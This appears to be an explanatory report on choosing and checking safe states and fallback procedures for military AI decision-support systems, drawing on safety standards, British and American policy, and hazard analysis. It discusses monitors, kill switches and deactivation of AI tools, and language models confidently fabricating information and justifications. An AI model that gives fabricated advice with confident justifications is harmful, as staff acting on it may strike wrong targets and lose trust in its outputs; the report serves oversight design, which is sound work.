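# Safe states for military AI decision support: choosing one, falling back to it, and checking that the fallback works

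## What a safe state is, and why advice is a hard case

A safe state is a condition of a system in which the risk of harm is acceptable after something has gone wrong, or after the people in charge have stopped trusting the system. Engineers choose the safe state in advance and build the fallback, which is the move to it from normal operation. Railway signalling, process plants and cars all have standards for this.

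The same problem now arises with software that advises military staff. A decision-support system ranks targets, fuses sensor reports, summarises intelligence or proposes plans. People use its output to make decisions, and the system does not carry out the action itself. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the staff will do if the software fails or they stop trusting it.

### A train and an aircraft

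The classic example is the air brake on a train. A pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train, and while the pressure stays up, a valve on each carriage keeps the brakes off. When the pressure drops, the valve releases air from a reservoir on the carriage, which applies the brakes. A burst pipe therefore stops the train, and so does a broken coupling, because it tears the pipe apart. This works even if nobody notices the fault and no computer is running.

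The design relies on the fact that a stationary train is nearly always safe. An aircraft can't safely be switched off in flight, because its safe state is stopped on the ground and it has to keep flying to get there. A pilot who loses one of two engines steadies the aircraft on the other, turns towards a suitable airport and lands, and needs working controls at every stage.

Like an aircraft in flight, a military decision support system often cannot be made safe by switching it off. A headquarters that depends on a fused picture of incoming missiles is still in danger when the screen goes blank.

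### Three standards, three wordings

The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety electronics. Its volume of definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), describes a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". EUC stands for equipment under control, meaning the machine, plant or vehicle that can do the harm, as distinct from the electronics that control it. A note adds that equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one, and that some safe states last only as long as somebody or something keeps controlling the equipment, whether for a short time or indefinitely. The aircraft on one engine is an example of both, because it is in an intermediate state until it lands and the crew must keep flying it until then.

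IEC also defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and tolerable risk as the risk accepted in a given context based on society's current values. A safe state can therefore carry some risk, and what counts as safe depends on the context. For example, a blank targeting screen that is harmless in an exercise may be fatal when a unit is under attack.

ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, defines a safe state as an "operating mode, in case of a failure, of an item" that is "without an unreasonable level of risk". An item is the vehicle system in question. *Safe state* (CCAM Taxonomy, 2025), from an EU-funded glossary for automated driving, reproduces this wording. IEC 62425, the standard for railway signalling, defines a safe state as "a condition which continues to preserve safety" (IEC, 2007).

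These look like paraphrases of one another, but they differ in ways that matter for software that gives advice.

The car definition applies only after a failure, whereas the general definition also covers equipment in normal running. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, separates control systems, which keep the equipment continuously safe while it does its job, from protection systems, which put it into a safer state even if that interrupts the job. The restriction to failures is awkward for machine learning, because staff may need a safe state when arguably nothing has failed. Suppose an enemy repaints its vehicles and an image classifier starts to miss them. The software is running as built, but it has left its operational design domain, the conditions for which its makers designed it and showed that it works.

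Only the railway definition includes time, through the word "continues". A train's air reservoirs leak, so its air brakes will not hold it on a slope indefinitely, and crews set hand brakes when they leave it standing. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) handles the same problem with a separate term, "emergency operation". A vehicle system may enter this mode when it cannot reach its safe state directly or in time, or cannot stay in it. The mode has a stated maximum duration, and ISO counts it as safe only because it is short. Similarly, staff may rank targets well by hand for one night but do it badly if they have to keep going for a month.

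A workable definition for decision support combines parts of each. A safe state is a defined condition of the whole system, including its people, in which the risk of harm is acceptable after a fault or a loss of trust. Its description must include how long the people can maintain it.

### Fail-safe and its relatives

A fail-safe design goes to a safe state when it fails, and usually stops providing its service. For example, a train stops and the passengers wait. In the current edition of the railway standard, IEC (2025) defines "fail-safe" as "able to enter or remain in a safe state" when a failure occurs.

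A fail-operational design keeps the essential function running after a failure because stopping it would be dangerous. For example, airliners with electronic flight controls carry several flight-control computers so that if one fails, the others keep moving the control surfaces.

A fail-silent component gives a correct output or none at all. One way to approximate this is to run the same program on two processors, compare their outputs cycle by cycle, and cut the output at the first mismatch. Silence helps only if the receiver treats it as a warning, as the valve on the railway carriage does.

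In degraded mode, a system runs with fewer functions, tighter limits or more human checking than normal. For example, if an engine sensor fails, a car may limit its speed but still let the driver reach a garage.

The terms can apply at different levels of the same organisation. A ranking program can be fail-silent while the headquarters that uses it is fail-operational. When the program fails, it stops producing its list, and the officers carry on with maps, raw reports and telephones.

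There is reason to be cautious about the term "fail safe", which IEC deliberately left out of the 1998 edition of its general standard. IEC explained that the concept may be useful where engineers know the failure modes well and the system is fairly simple, but that the standard had to cover systems of every degree of complexity. Unlike an air brake, which meets both conditions, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent answers) meets neither.

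### What military decision-support AI does

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an invented but realistic case. Analysts ask the system to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts in which civilians mention unusual movements. It returns a ranked list in which each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the likely harm to nearby civilians.

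An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions. Then new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move. The analyst asks again, this time only for forces already on station. The new option uses a munition with a larger blast radius, so the estimate of civilian harm rises. An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the larger risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

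The software has fired nothing. It has, however, chosen which targets the people looked at, in what order, and with which numbers attached.

The best-known working example is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the US company Palantir. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, through Maven in the 2026 campaign against Iran. It generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days by the Pentagon's count, and the book *Project Maven* reports a later peak of 5,000 targets in a single day.

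A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds around the clock, and 5,000 is one every 17 seconds. The 13,000 strikes are the total for the campaign, and not necessarily all of them began as machine recommendations. A rate for a whole command also does not give the minutes any one officer spent on a target, since many people work in parallel. The figures do show that going back to the previous way of working would be a large change. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo of the first day at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A command that planned around the faster pace cannot expect the same output from the same staff without the software.

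### Why advice is harder than brakes

A decision-support system outputs information, and wrong information can look exactly like right information. A burst pipe changes the pressure in the pipe, but a bad target list can have the same columns, confident tone and precise coordinates as a good one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it, which removes one of the signs of error a careful reader would look for.

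How often this happens varies widely with the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models gave invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, and to as many as 94 percent of questions about things that do not exist. The percentages should not be applied to Maven, because the models tested date from early 2025 or before and short factual questions differ from targeting work. The spread is more informative, because it shows that a staff officer cannot use a model's record on one kind of question to predict how it will do on another.

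Fowler's account of safety functions gives a way to state the problem. A safety function, such as a signal or a warning, reduces risk by some amount when it works perfectly. Two kinds of failure eat into that:

actual risk reduction = greatest possible reduction − loss − corruption

Loss means that the function does not operate when people need it. Corruption means that it operates at the wrong time or in the wrong way. Fowler stresses that the two differ in kind, because loss only takes away a benefit, whereas corruption adds a risk that would not exist if nobody had installed the function.

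Switching off a decision-support system removes the corruption term from the equation but makes the loss total. This is an improvement only if the system has been doing more harm than good. Otherwise, a fallback channel has to supply part of the benefit. The fallback channel is whatever does the work after the switch, such as simpler software, an earlier model, raw data on a display or staff working by hand. The equation fits decision support imperfectly, because much of the software's purpose is speed or military advantage, and only some of its functions, such as the civilian-harm estimate, are safety functions in Fowler's sense. But it still explains why turning a system off when in doubt is doubtful as a rule for a headquarters, even though it is sound for a train.

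Comparing two sources can catch errors that look normal, but it can fail when one cause affects both sources. In an ISO example, a system has two temperature sensors and goes to its safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If a single cause pushes both readings off in the same direction, the difference stays under 5 °C and the system doesn't go to its safe state. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Two language models that learned from similar text, or that read the same faked sensor report, can agree and both be wrong. In war there may also be no correct answer to compare with until much later. CSET points out that no system can remove the uncertainty from a question such as what the enemy will do.

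Advice is also a hard case because a faulty recommendation does no harm until a person accepts it, whereas a faulty brake acts directly on the wheels.

The usual defence of such systems is that the officer can refuse their advice. This can be a real protection, but it depends on the officer actually checking the advice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the system shapes the decision before the officer is involved, because the officer chooses among options that the software has already selected and framed. They add that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and check it too little, is strongest when a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation and time is short. They don't report how often officers overrule a system like Maven, so the size of the effect there remains unclear. Still, the mechanism is plausible enough that a fallback plan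 should not assume the officer will catch the error unaided.

When a person stands between a system and its effects, the safe state has to describe people as well as equipment. In Fowler's worked example of a pedestrian crossing, the traffic lights turn red, drivers stop at the line, and the pedestrian signal changes to "go" only after a delay. Pedestrians and moving vehicles must never occupy the crossing together. Inspecting the lamps alone could not confirm this, because it depends on what drivers and pedestrians do. IEC 61508 allows a person to form part of a safety-related system but, as Fowler notes, does not treat the human side of the design in detail.

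In a headquarters, a safe state depends mostly on what the staff do. "The ranking module is off" describes only the software. A safe state also has to specify who ranks targets now, from which data, at what pace and with whose approval, and what happens to the list the module produced an hour ago. That list may already be in a briefing, another unit's plan or a commander's memory, and switching the module off does not remove it. The staff may also have lost practice at the manual work. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list such deskilling among the consequences of repeated deference to AI recommendations.

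### Detect, decide, switch, hold, return

Any fallback, on a railway or in a headquarters, goes through five steps.

The first step is to detect that something is wrong. A person may notice, or a monitor (a separate component that watches the AI, its inputs or its surroundings) may detect it. IEC calls the time between when a fault occurs and when it is discovered the fault detection time. This delay hardly matters for an air brake, but for advice it can be long, and people act on the advice in the meantime. At the pace of Maven's first day in Iran, a fault that went undetected for six hours could have affected about 250 targets.

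The second step is to decide whether the sign is enough to act on. This requires a trigger, a stated condition that starts the fallback. The trigger may be an instrument reading or a person's order. The air brake combines this step with the first. Decision support usually cannot, because the signs are ambiguous and a spurious fallback (one started when nothing was wrong) deprives the staff of help they may need.

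The next step is the switch from the AI to the fallback channel. In railway terminology, enforcing a safe state after a hazardous fault is detected is called negation, and IEC measures negation time from the detection of the fault to the moment the safe state is in force. The period of danger is the detection time plus the negation time, so a very fast switch helps little if detection is slow.

The fourth step is to hold the safe state for as long as necessary. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), the current edition of the signalling standard, has a separate clause on retaining the safe state. A train can be held with hand brakes. To stay in the safe state, a military staff needs enough trained people for the next shift and the one after, a pace of work they can sustain, and a way to stop a tired officer from quietly reopening the application that everyone agreed to close.

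The last step is to return to normal operation. A named person has to decide, based on evidence, whether the system is fit for use again. Appearing to work normally is weak evidence if the system also appeared to work normally during the original fault. Somebody also has to trace the advice the system gave between the fault and the switch to the fallback, and withdraw whatever was wrong, because repairing the software does not correct a target list that has already been sent out.

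## What military rules and safety standards require

British policy has the most detailed rules on what should happen when military AI goes wrong, and these rules cover software that gives advice. The most detailed American rules cover weapons. The broader principles that the United States and its allies apply to all military AI deal with failure in about a sentence each. None of these texts specifies a safe state for a headquarters.

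### Britain's directive, paragraph by paragraph

The main British text is Part 1 of Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It explicitly covers decision support, such as developing courses of action, allocating tasks and planning logistics. It exempts common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot only where the material they produce carries low risk. The rules therefore arguably apply to a staff officer who uses an office tool to summarise intelligence for a strike.

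In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice that staff are to apply as far as possible. These are the paragraphs that bear most directly on fallback:

| Paragraph | Force | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | should | Identify other sources for the information that the AI provides as advice, and the origin of those sources |
| 75 | must | Define the operating context, explain it to operators and risk owners, and put limits on the system's behaviour |
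| 78 | must | Define and demonstrate the response to foreseeable inputs outside the intended design |
| 82 | must | Analyse the effects of reasonable failure modes, design against them where possible, and tell the risk owner what remains |
| 91 | must | Halt deployment "in a safe manner" if ethical risks are unacceptable; take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until a review at the appropriate level |
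| 129 | "essential" | Train users on situations that trigger "reversionary" (fallback) ways of working |
| 171 | must | Demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs outside the operational design domain |
| 179 | must | Monitor the surroundings to check that the system is still inside its domain |
| 180 | must, then should | Monitor performance (must); have a subject expert check output that supports important or risky decisions (should) |
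| 209 | must | Assure behaviour wherever the system can be expected to leave its domain, and consider carefully whether it should fail safe or fail operational |

Suppose a brigade headquarters uses a tool that finds and ranks enemy vehicles in drone images of open desert. Paragraph 75 allows limits of place, time or function. The team could confine the tool to one area of the map, have it reject images more than an hour old, or let it rank vehicles but not suggest weapons. Under paragraphs 78 and 171, the team must show what the tool does when it is given images of a town. It might reject the images, or pass them on unranked with a warning. Under either paragraph, the team would find it hard to defend a tool that confidently ranked vehicles it was not designed to recognise.

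Paragraph 82 extends the analysis to connected systems, so the team must consider errors that spread to other systems as well as faults within its own software. For example, if the ranking tool misses a missile launcher and its output feeds a route-planning tool, the second tool can plot a flight path within the launcher's range.

Several paragraphs apply to fallback without mentioning it. Where a system has more than one mode of operation, paragraph 54 requires an assessment of its effects on people in every mode, and paragraph 125 requires an analysis of which tasks fall to people and which to the AI in every mode. This includes degraded modes, so the team must do both analyses for them too. If the fallback channel is an earlier version of the model, paragraph 166 requires the risk owner to have enough information about that version to understand the risk before anyone reuses it. Where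 AI replaces an older method, paragraph 76 requires the team to consider whether the older method's performance targets are still acceptable. Measuring the older method for this purpose also shows how much performance the staff would lose by going back to it.

There are two kinds of monitoring because a system can go wrong in two ways. In the earlier example of the repainted vehicles, performance monitoring under paragraph 180 may be slow to reveal the problem, because staff often learn the right answer late or never. The check on surroundings under paragraph 179 could reveal it sooner, if someone compares the vehicles in current images with those the designers used. The ministry requires both checks at an "appropriate" rate but gives no figure.

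The extra check by an expert is only a "should", and so is paragraph 42, the one paragraph in the table written specifically for advice. Its stated purpose is to show how much the AI influences an operator's decisions, and it doesn't require anyone to keep the alternative sources ready for use. Still, a fallback plan would start with a list of alternatives. The origin of each source matters because two sources that draw on the same drone feed will both fail if that feed does.

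Paragraph 91 comes closest to a rule on when to switch a system off. It applies once staff have found the system to be outside acceptable bounds, so an officer's suspicion may not be enough. The requirement to halt "in a safe manner" seems to let staff who depend on the system bring up a replacement first, but the requirement to take a system outside those bounds out of use has no exception for dependence. A team can satisfy both requirements by preparing the replacement in advance, so that removing the system takes minutes.

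The word "essential" in paragraph 129 has no defined force. Paragraph 185 is firmer because it requires staff to have appropriate training and supervision until they are competent. It would be difficult to call operators competent if they had never worked without the tool, so the cautious reading is that fallback practice is compulsory.

Even the directive's "must" requirements allow some flexibility. In a cover note, the Ministry of Defence describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that cannot comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The directive also allows "tailoring", meaning departures from requirements that some AI cannot meet, but the team must then assess and manage the added risk. But under paragraph 206, teams must not adopt AI where the difficulty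 of assuring it creates too much risk.

Version 1.1 of JSP 936, dated November 2024, appears to be the current one. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed that version in April 2026 in its entry *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*. The ministry has committed to reviewing the text at least every two years, so the next review is due by November 2026. The Defence AI Centre has issued an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* with working detail, and the law firm Burges Salmon treats it as an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects in practice.

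### Monitors, overrides and kill switches in aviation

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) is more specific about hardware and software. The authority regulates British military flying, and its notice covers AI that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The notice is guidance and adds no compulsory duties.

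The authority recommends that early projects use models that stay fixed after training. It also suggests safety monitors developed with traditional software methods, which can limit what the whole system does. It reasons that engineers cannot test an AI component in every foreseeable condition, so they should expect some anomalous behaviour and design the rest of the system to contain it. A conventional monitor can be simple enough to verify thoroughly even when the model is not.

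The notice mentions manual overrides and kill switches only in its section on uncrewed aircraft that do not go through full certification. If such an aircraft uses software that keeps adapting in service to perform a safety function, the authority expects a gap in the safety evidence. Closing the gap "may require" overrides, kill switches or a "safety net" design; operational measures; or both. The notice therefore does not set a general British requirement for a kill switch.

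The closest example of an advisory system in the notice is a virtual "co-controller" that helps an air traffic controller detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft. The authority wants the applicant to agree with it on how to assure such equipment, and does not mention a kill switch. A conventional monitor would suit this task, because a short program can calculate whether the advised headings keep two aircraft the minimum distance apart. Target ranking has fewer limits that a program can check this way. A program can compare every entry with a list of protected sites, but it cannot calculate whether the right vehicle is ranked first.

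### The United States and its allies

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", commits the department to building AI with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. NATO adopted a very similar commitment, called governability, in 2021. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, repeats the commitment as something states should do, but it is not legally binding.

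These commitments cover advisory systems as well as weapons, but a small difference in their wording matters for a headquarters. NATO and the signatories of the declaration give disengaging or deactivating a system as one example of a suitable response, which leaves room for others, such as moving to a degraded mode or an older model. The American principle mentions only disengagement and deactivation, so a department could comply by fitting an off switch, even if using it would leave staff with nothing to work with.

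The effect of such principles depends on whether project teams follow them. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets of responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed projects' use of the tenets. The office surveyed ten officials, each working on one of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment.

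Ten officials are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The answers on monitoring are still worrying for fallback, because staff cannot respond to a fault that nobody detects. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the text is a memo and "not a department instruction". The equivalent British duty, in paragraph 180, uses the word "must".

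Firmer American rules exist for weapons. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, goes back to 2012, when, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) recounts, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it. In its January 2023 edition, if a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it has to end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Operators also need clear procedures for turning functions on and off. For most weapons, holding fire is an obvious safe state. (An air-defence battery under attack is an exception.)

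The directive covers only some decision support. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that cue targets to an operator or prioritize selected targets, so it covers ranking software built into a weapon. A separate program that ranks targets for a headquarters is not a weapon system under the directive, even if its list leads to the same strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right, and acknowledges that this would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update to the existing definitions.

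The distinction may become harder to maintain. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text describes an expected move from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

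If the doctrine's forecast comes true, and software starts the action while a person only watches, the fallback must stop an action that is already under way. A safe state designed for software that only gives advice would not be adequate, so engineers should revisit the whole analysis when the human role changes. Paragraph 58 of Britain's JSP 936 likewise requires teams to re-examine how people exert control when the context of use changes.

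### The push for speed in 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy aims to put new commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release. It also sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. These include much of the American policy relevant to fallback, such as the 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09, because the department made those rules itself.

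President Trump followed in June with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum argues for speed on the grounds that earlier administrations slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy and made the military dependent on single vendors, while competitors fielded their own AI with little regard for human oversight. Delay can do harm, since a unit without a working tool may miss an incoming attack or misjudge who is near a target.

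Under the memorandum's assurance requirements, AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where controllability means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This covers detection and response in general terms, for decision support as well as weapons. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which would include recovery from a malfunction or an attack, but none of the public directives uses the term. The White House also ordered a classified annex, which may go further.

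The American and British definitions of robustness differ, which could cause difficulty for anyone supplying both countries. The American text defines it as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. JSP 936 defines it as responding appropriately to inputs outside the intended design, and the ministry warns that AI cannot be expected to be reliable on such inputs. A tool that stops ranking vehicles when it detects a town would meet the British definition, but a buyer using the American one might judge it not robust. A supplier could resolve this by claiming robustness for the whole system, in which a human team or a simpler program maintains the level of performance after the model stops.

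The memorandum's rule on vendors affects the design of a switch most directly. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The grammar leaves unclear whether a vendor could hold a remote off switch with the government's approval. On the cautious reading it could not, so the government has to hold the controls, and a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault has to warn the user.

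This rule helps with fallback, because a vendor should not be able to withdraw an older model that the staff keep in reserve. But it also requires the government's own staff to have the skill and authority to switch the system off quickly. According to KJZZ, the Pentagon division that manages education on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

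Outside reactions to the memorandum were divided. Rocco, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomes it as a modernisation in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

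For fallback, the more serious objection to speed is that a new model can fail on different inputs from the old one, so changing models may leave the monitor's thresholds and the staff's sense of the model's weaknesses out of date. Under paragraph 172 of JSP 936, British teams must retest both existing and new behaviours after an update. An American team that takes on each new model within 30 days needs to do the same work in that time or keep the old model running until it has finished. The memorandum requires several vendors, which helps a little because a second model may be available when the first fails, though both could fail from the same cause.

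The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and it requires annual reviews after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the January 2023 edition as the core policy in June. Anyone designing to the directive should check for a later edition, and in particular for a new definition that includes targeting software.

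### Safety standards

These policies leave the engineering to standards. JSP 936 refers British teams to two Defence Standards, 00-056 for the safety of whole systems and 00-055 for the software and programmable electronics inside them. The ministry notes that 00-055 covers machine learning but no other kind of AI. It also asks teams to use civil standards where possible and consult military ones for needs the civil ones don't cover.

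The basic civil standard is IEC 61508, the source of the first definition of a safe state in the previous section. Its second edition dates from 2010, and a third was still in draft in 2025. The second edition grades safety functions by four integrity levels, which set how dependable each function has to be, and it recommends against using AI to correct faults at the upper three. It has no method for showing that a large trained model meets any of the levels. A team that follows it would normally use conventional software for the safety function instead of AI.

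In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on this gap. It classifies AI by its role in a safety function, including whether it can make decisions automatically, and by how far existing safety standards can cover the technology. It also describes designs that switch from an AI component to a simpler one. A technical report contains no requirements, so a supplier cannot claim certification against it. The two bodies have been drafting a technical specification, TS 22440, that would set requirements.

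IEC 63187 is the project closest to military needs. It began as a defence version of IEC 61508, like the existing versions for process plants and machinery. That approach starts from one piece of equipment under control and is used to determine how reliable its safety functions must be. In a defence programme, however, many systems with different owners work together, and their interactions can cause harm even if no component fails. The drafters therefore rebuilt the standard around systems engineering, with safety requirements for each level of a large system and for the organisations responsible for it.

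That is a much better match for decision support. In the brigade example, the drone, the ranking tool and the artillery might each meet its own specification, yet the headquarters could still strike the wrong vehicle because the tool received an old image with no timestamp. IEC 63187 was still a draft in 2024, so anyone citing it in a contract should identify the exact version. Until a final edition is in force, it is probably more useful as a way of thinking about the problem than as a standard to comply with.

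### What the designer still has to decide

A British team could arguably comply with every "must" in the table above and still leave its staff without a fallback channel. To comply, it would have to define the tool's limits, analyse its failures, monitor it, consider whether it should fail safe or fail operational, and have a procedure to take it out of use. Identifying other sources of information is only a "should", and no paragraph requires the team to show that staff can work from those sources at the speed the operation needs.

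The team must also decide how often to check the system, how large a drop in performance justifies a fallback, and how many missed targets or spurious fallbacks are acceptable. None of the texts sets a maximum time in the safe state. Paragraph 91 calls for a review before a system returns to use, but does not specify who conducts it or what evidence would be enough.

The largest omission is how to handle advice already given. Paragraph 40 of JSP 936 requires a label on any document or image produced using AI, which helps staff find suspect material after a fault. The label does not have to show the model version or the time, so staff might not be able to tell which advice came before the fault and which came after. The directive also does not specifically require anyone to withdraw a bad target list from the units that received it.

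## Choosing the safe state for a given task

The rules leave the choice of safe state to the people who build and run a system. To choose, they can list the harms the system could lead to and the states they could fall back to, then estimate how much harm each state would leave. The best state depends on the task. Planners with two days to choose a bridge to strike have time to switch their software off and work without it, but a crew tracking an incoming missile may not.

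### Wrong, late and missing advice

Suppose a headquarters is using a decision support system to find a mobile rocket launcher. If the system marks a milk tanker as the launcher, the staff may strike the tanker. If it gives the right position twenty minutes late, the launcher may have left and a family may have parked there. If it gives no position, the launcher may fire. Switching the system off ends the wrong advice but makes late and missing advice more likely.

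A team can search for such harms with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Many older methods work out what happens if a component breaks, but STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile during a planned test. An antenna was in the dummy missile's way, so the software fired a live one instead. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed.

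In the first of the method's four steps, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that would lead to them. A hazard is a condition of the whole system that would lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. For a targeting headquarters, one hazard is nominating a place where there is no lawful target, and another is failing to nominate a launcher within range of friendly troops. Leveson and Thomas warn against using the word "unsafe" in the description of a hazard, because the description should define what unsafe means.

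Next, the team draws the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. In the headquarters, a commander directs analysts, the analysts direct the software, and displays and reports carry information back up. Third, the team examines each instruction for four kinds of error. Someone may fail to give it, give it when it would do harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, the team works out why each error might happen.

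The order to fall back can itself create a hazard. The handbook analyses a very similar order, a flight crew's command to switch off the computer that controls the wheel brakes. The crew can create a hazard by leaving the computer on when the brakes behave abnormally, by switching it off when it works normally and the aircraft needs its anti-skid function, or by switching it off before automatic braking has finished. In a headquarters, an officer could leave a faulty ranking tool running, switch off a working one during an attack, or switch the tool off before the manual team has reached its desks. Leveson and Thomas cover the case where the computer stays off too long by analysing the command to switch it back on, so the team should also analyse the order to switch the tool back on.

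The last step considers people and procedures. In one of the handbook's scenarios, the crew sees a fault indication but leaves the brake computer on because no procedure calls for switching it off. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists the usual human causes: poor feedback, a wrong idea of how the system behaves, and errors in procedures or instructions. For example, an analyst might take "high confidence" to mean that a person has already checked the nomination.

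*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that errors in timing and duration could be especially hard to overcome, because people and AI can work at very different speeds. A tool may reorder its list several times while an officer is still checking the top entry.

Teams can also apply STPA to software already in service, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out. But STPA is a worst-case method and doesn't estimate how often an error will happen or how much harm it will do. It can show that leaving a tool on and switching it off are both dangerous. To choose a safe state, the team also needs a list of alternatives and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be under each.

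### From a warning to a full stop

Teams usually have options besides leaving the system on or turning it off. The mildest is to keep it running, mark its output as suspect, and require a second person to check each item before it is passed on. This keeps every function available and can catch errors that a careful reader would notice. It takes staff time, and it achieves little if the second person looks at the same bad data as the first. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross, opens with the committee's own advice to design such systems so that users can check output against another source.

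Second checks can also become less effective. Vuletić (2026) argues in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* that time pressure reduces a commander's review to checking that the paperwork is in order, especially when the software has a good record. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how often this happens. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, by Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) at the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists operators ignoring the system as a failure, alongside operators trusting it too much. A warning that stays on the screen for a week could plausibly lead operators to ignore the system.

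A more drastic choice is to restrict the system to the functions or areas where staff still trust it. The brigade's vehicle-ranking tool, for example, might stay on only for desert images. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives a general form of this rule, which is to upgrade a model's safeguards when its capabilities outgrow them, or else limit the model to what they can cover. A restriction contains a fault whose boundaries the staff know, but it reduces coverage and fails if the fault extends further than they think.

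Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, report a stricter version from a NATO workshop. They suggest physically separating lethal equipment from the rest, so that learning software controls only the non-lethal equipment and a person or conventional means controls the lethal equipment. This separation protects less when the software gives advice, because a ranking tool on the non-lethal side still influences what people on the lethal side attack.

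The staff could instead switch to an earlier model that they have already validated, or to fixed rules. The ICRC notes that rule-based tools are easier to predict and explain because they always give the same output for the same input, but that they are less useful for complex judgements with unknowns that nobody can write into a rule. An older model protects against a fault introduced by an update. Neither option will help much with a faulty sensor, because both would receive the same bad data.

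A fallback rule that is simpler to apply may also be less effective. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) presents results from a student thesis that simulated a ship defending itself with a laser against a swarm of drones. The ship won 66 percent of 161 simulations when it shot at the closest drone first, and 89 percent of 112 when it shot at the armed drone first. "Closest first" would be the easier fallback because it needs only a distance, whereas "armed first" requires someone or something to recognise the weapon. The two sets of simulations differ in number and may differ in difficulty, so the 23-point gap is only a rough guide to how much less effective the simpler rule is.

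A fourth choice is to show only raw sensor data. Staff turn off the rankings, summaries and fused picture, and keep the radar plots, images and intercepted messages. This protects them from any fault in the interpreting software. They must interpret the data themselves, which is slow and requires people who can still read a radar plot. Showing raw data also doesn't protect them from a broken sensor or an enemy decoy.

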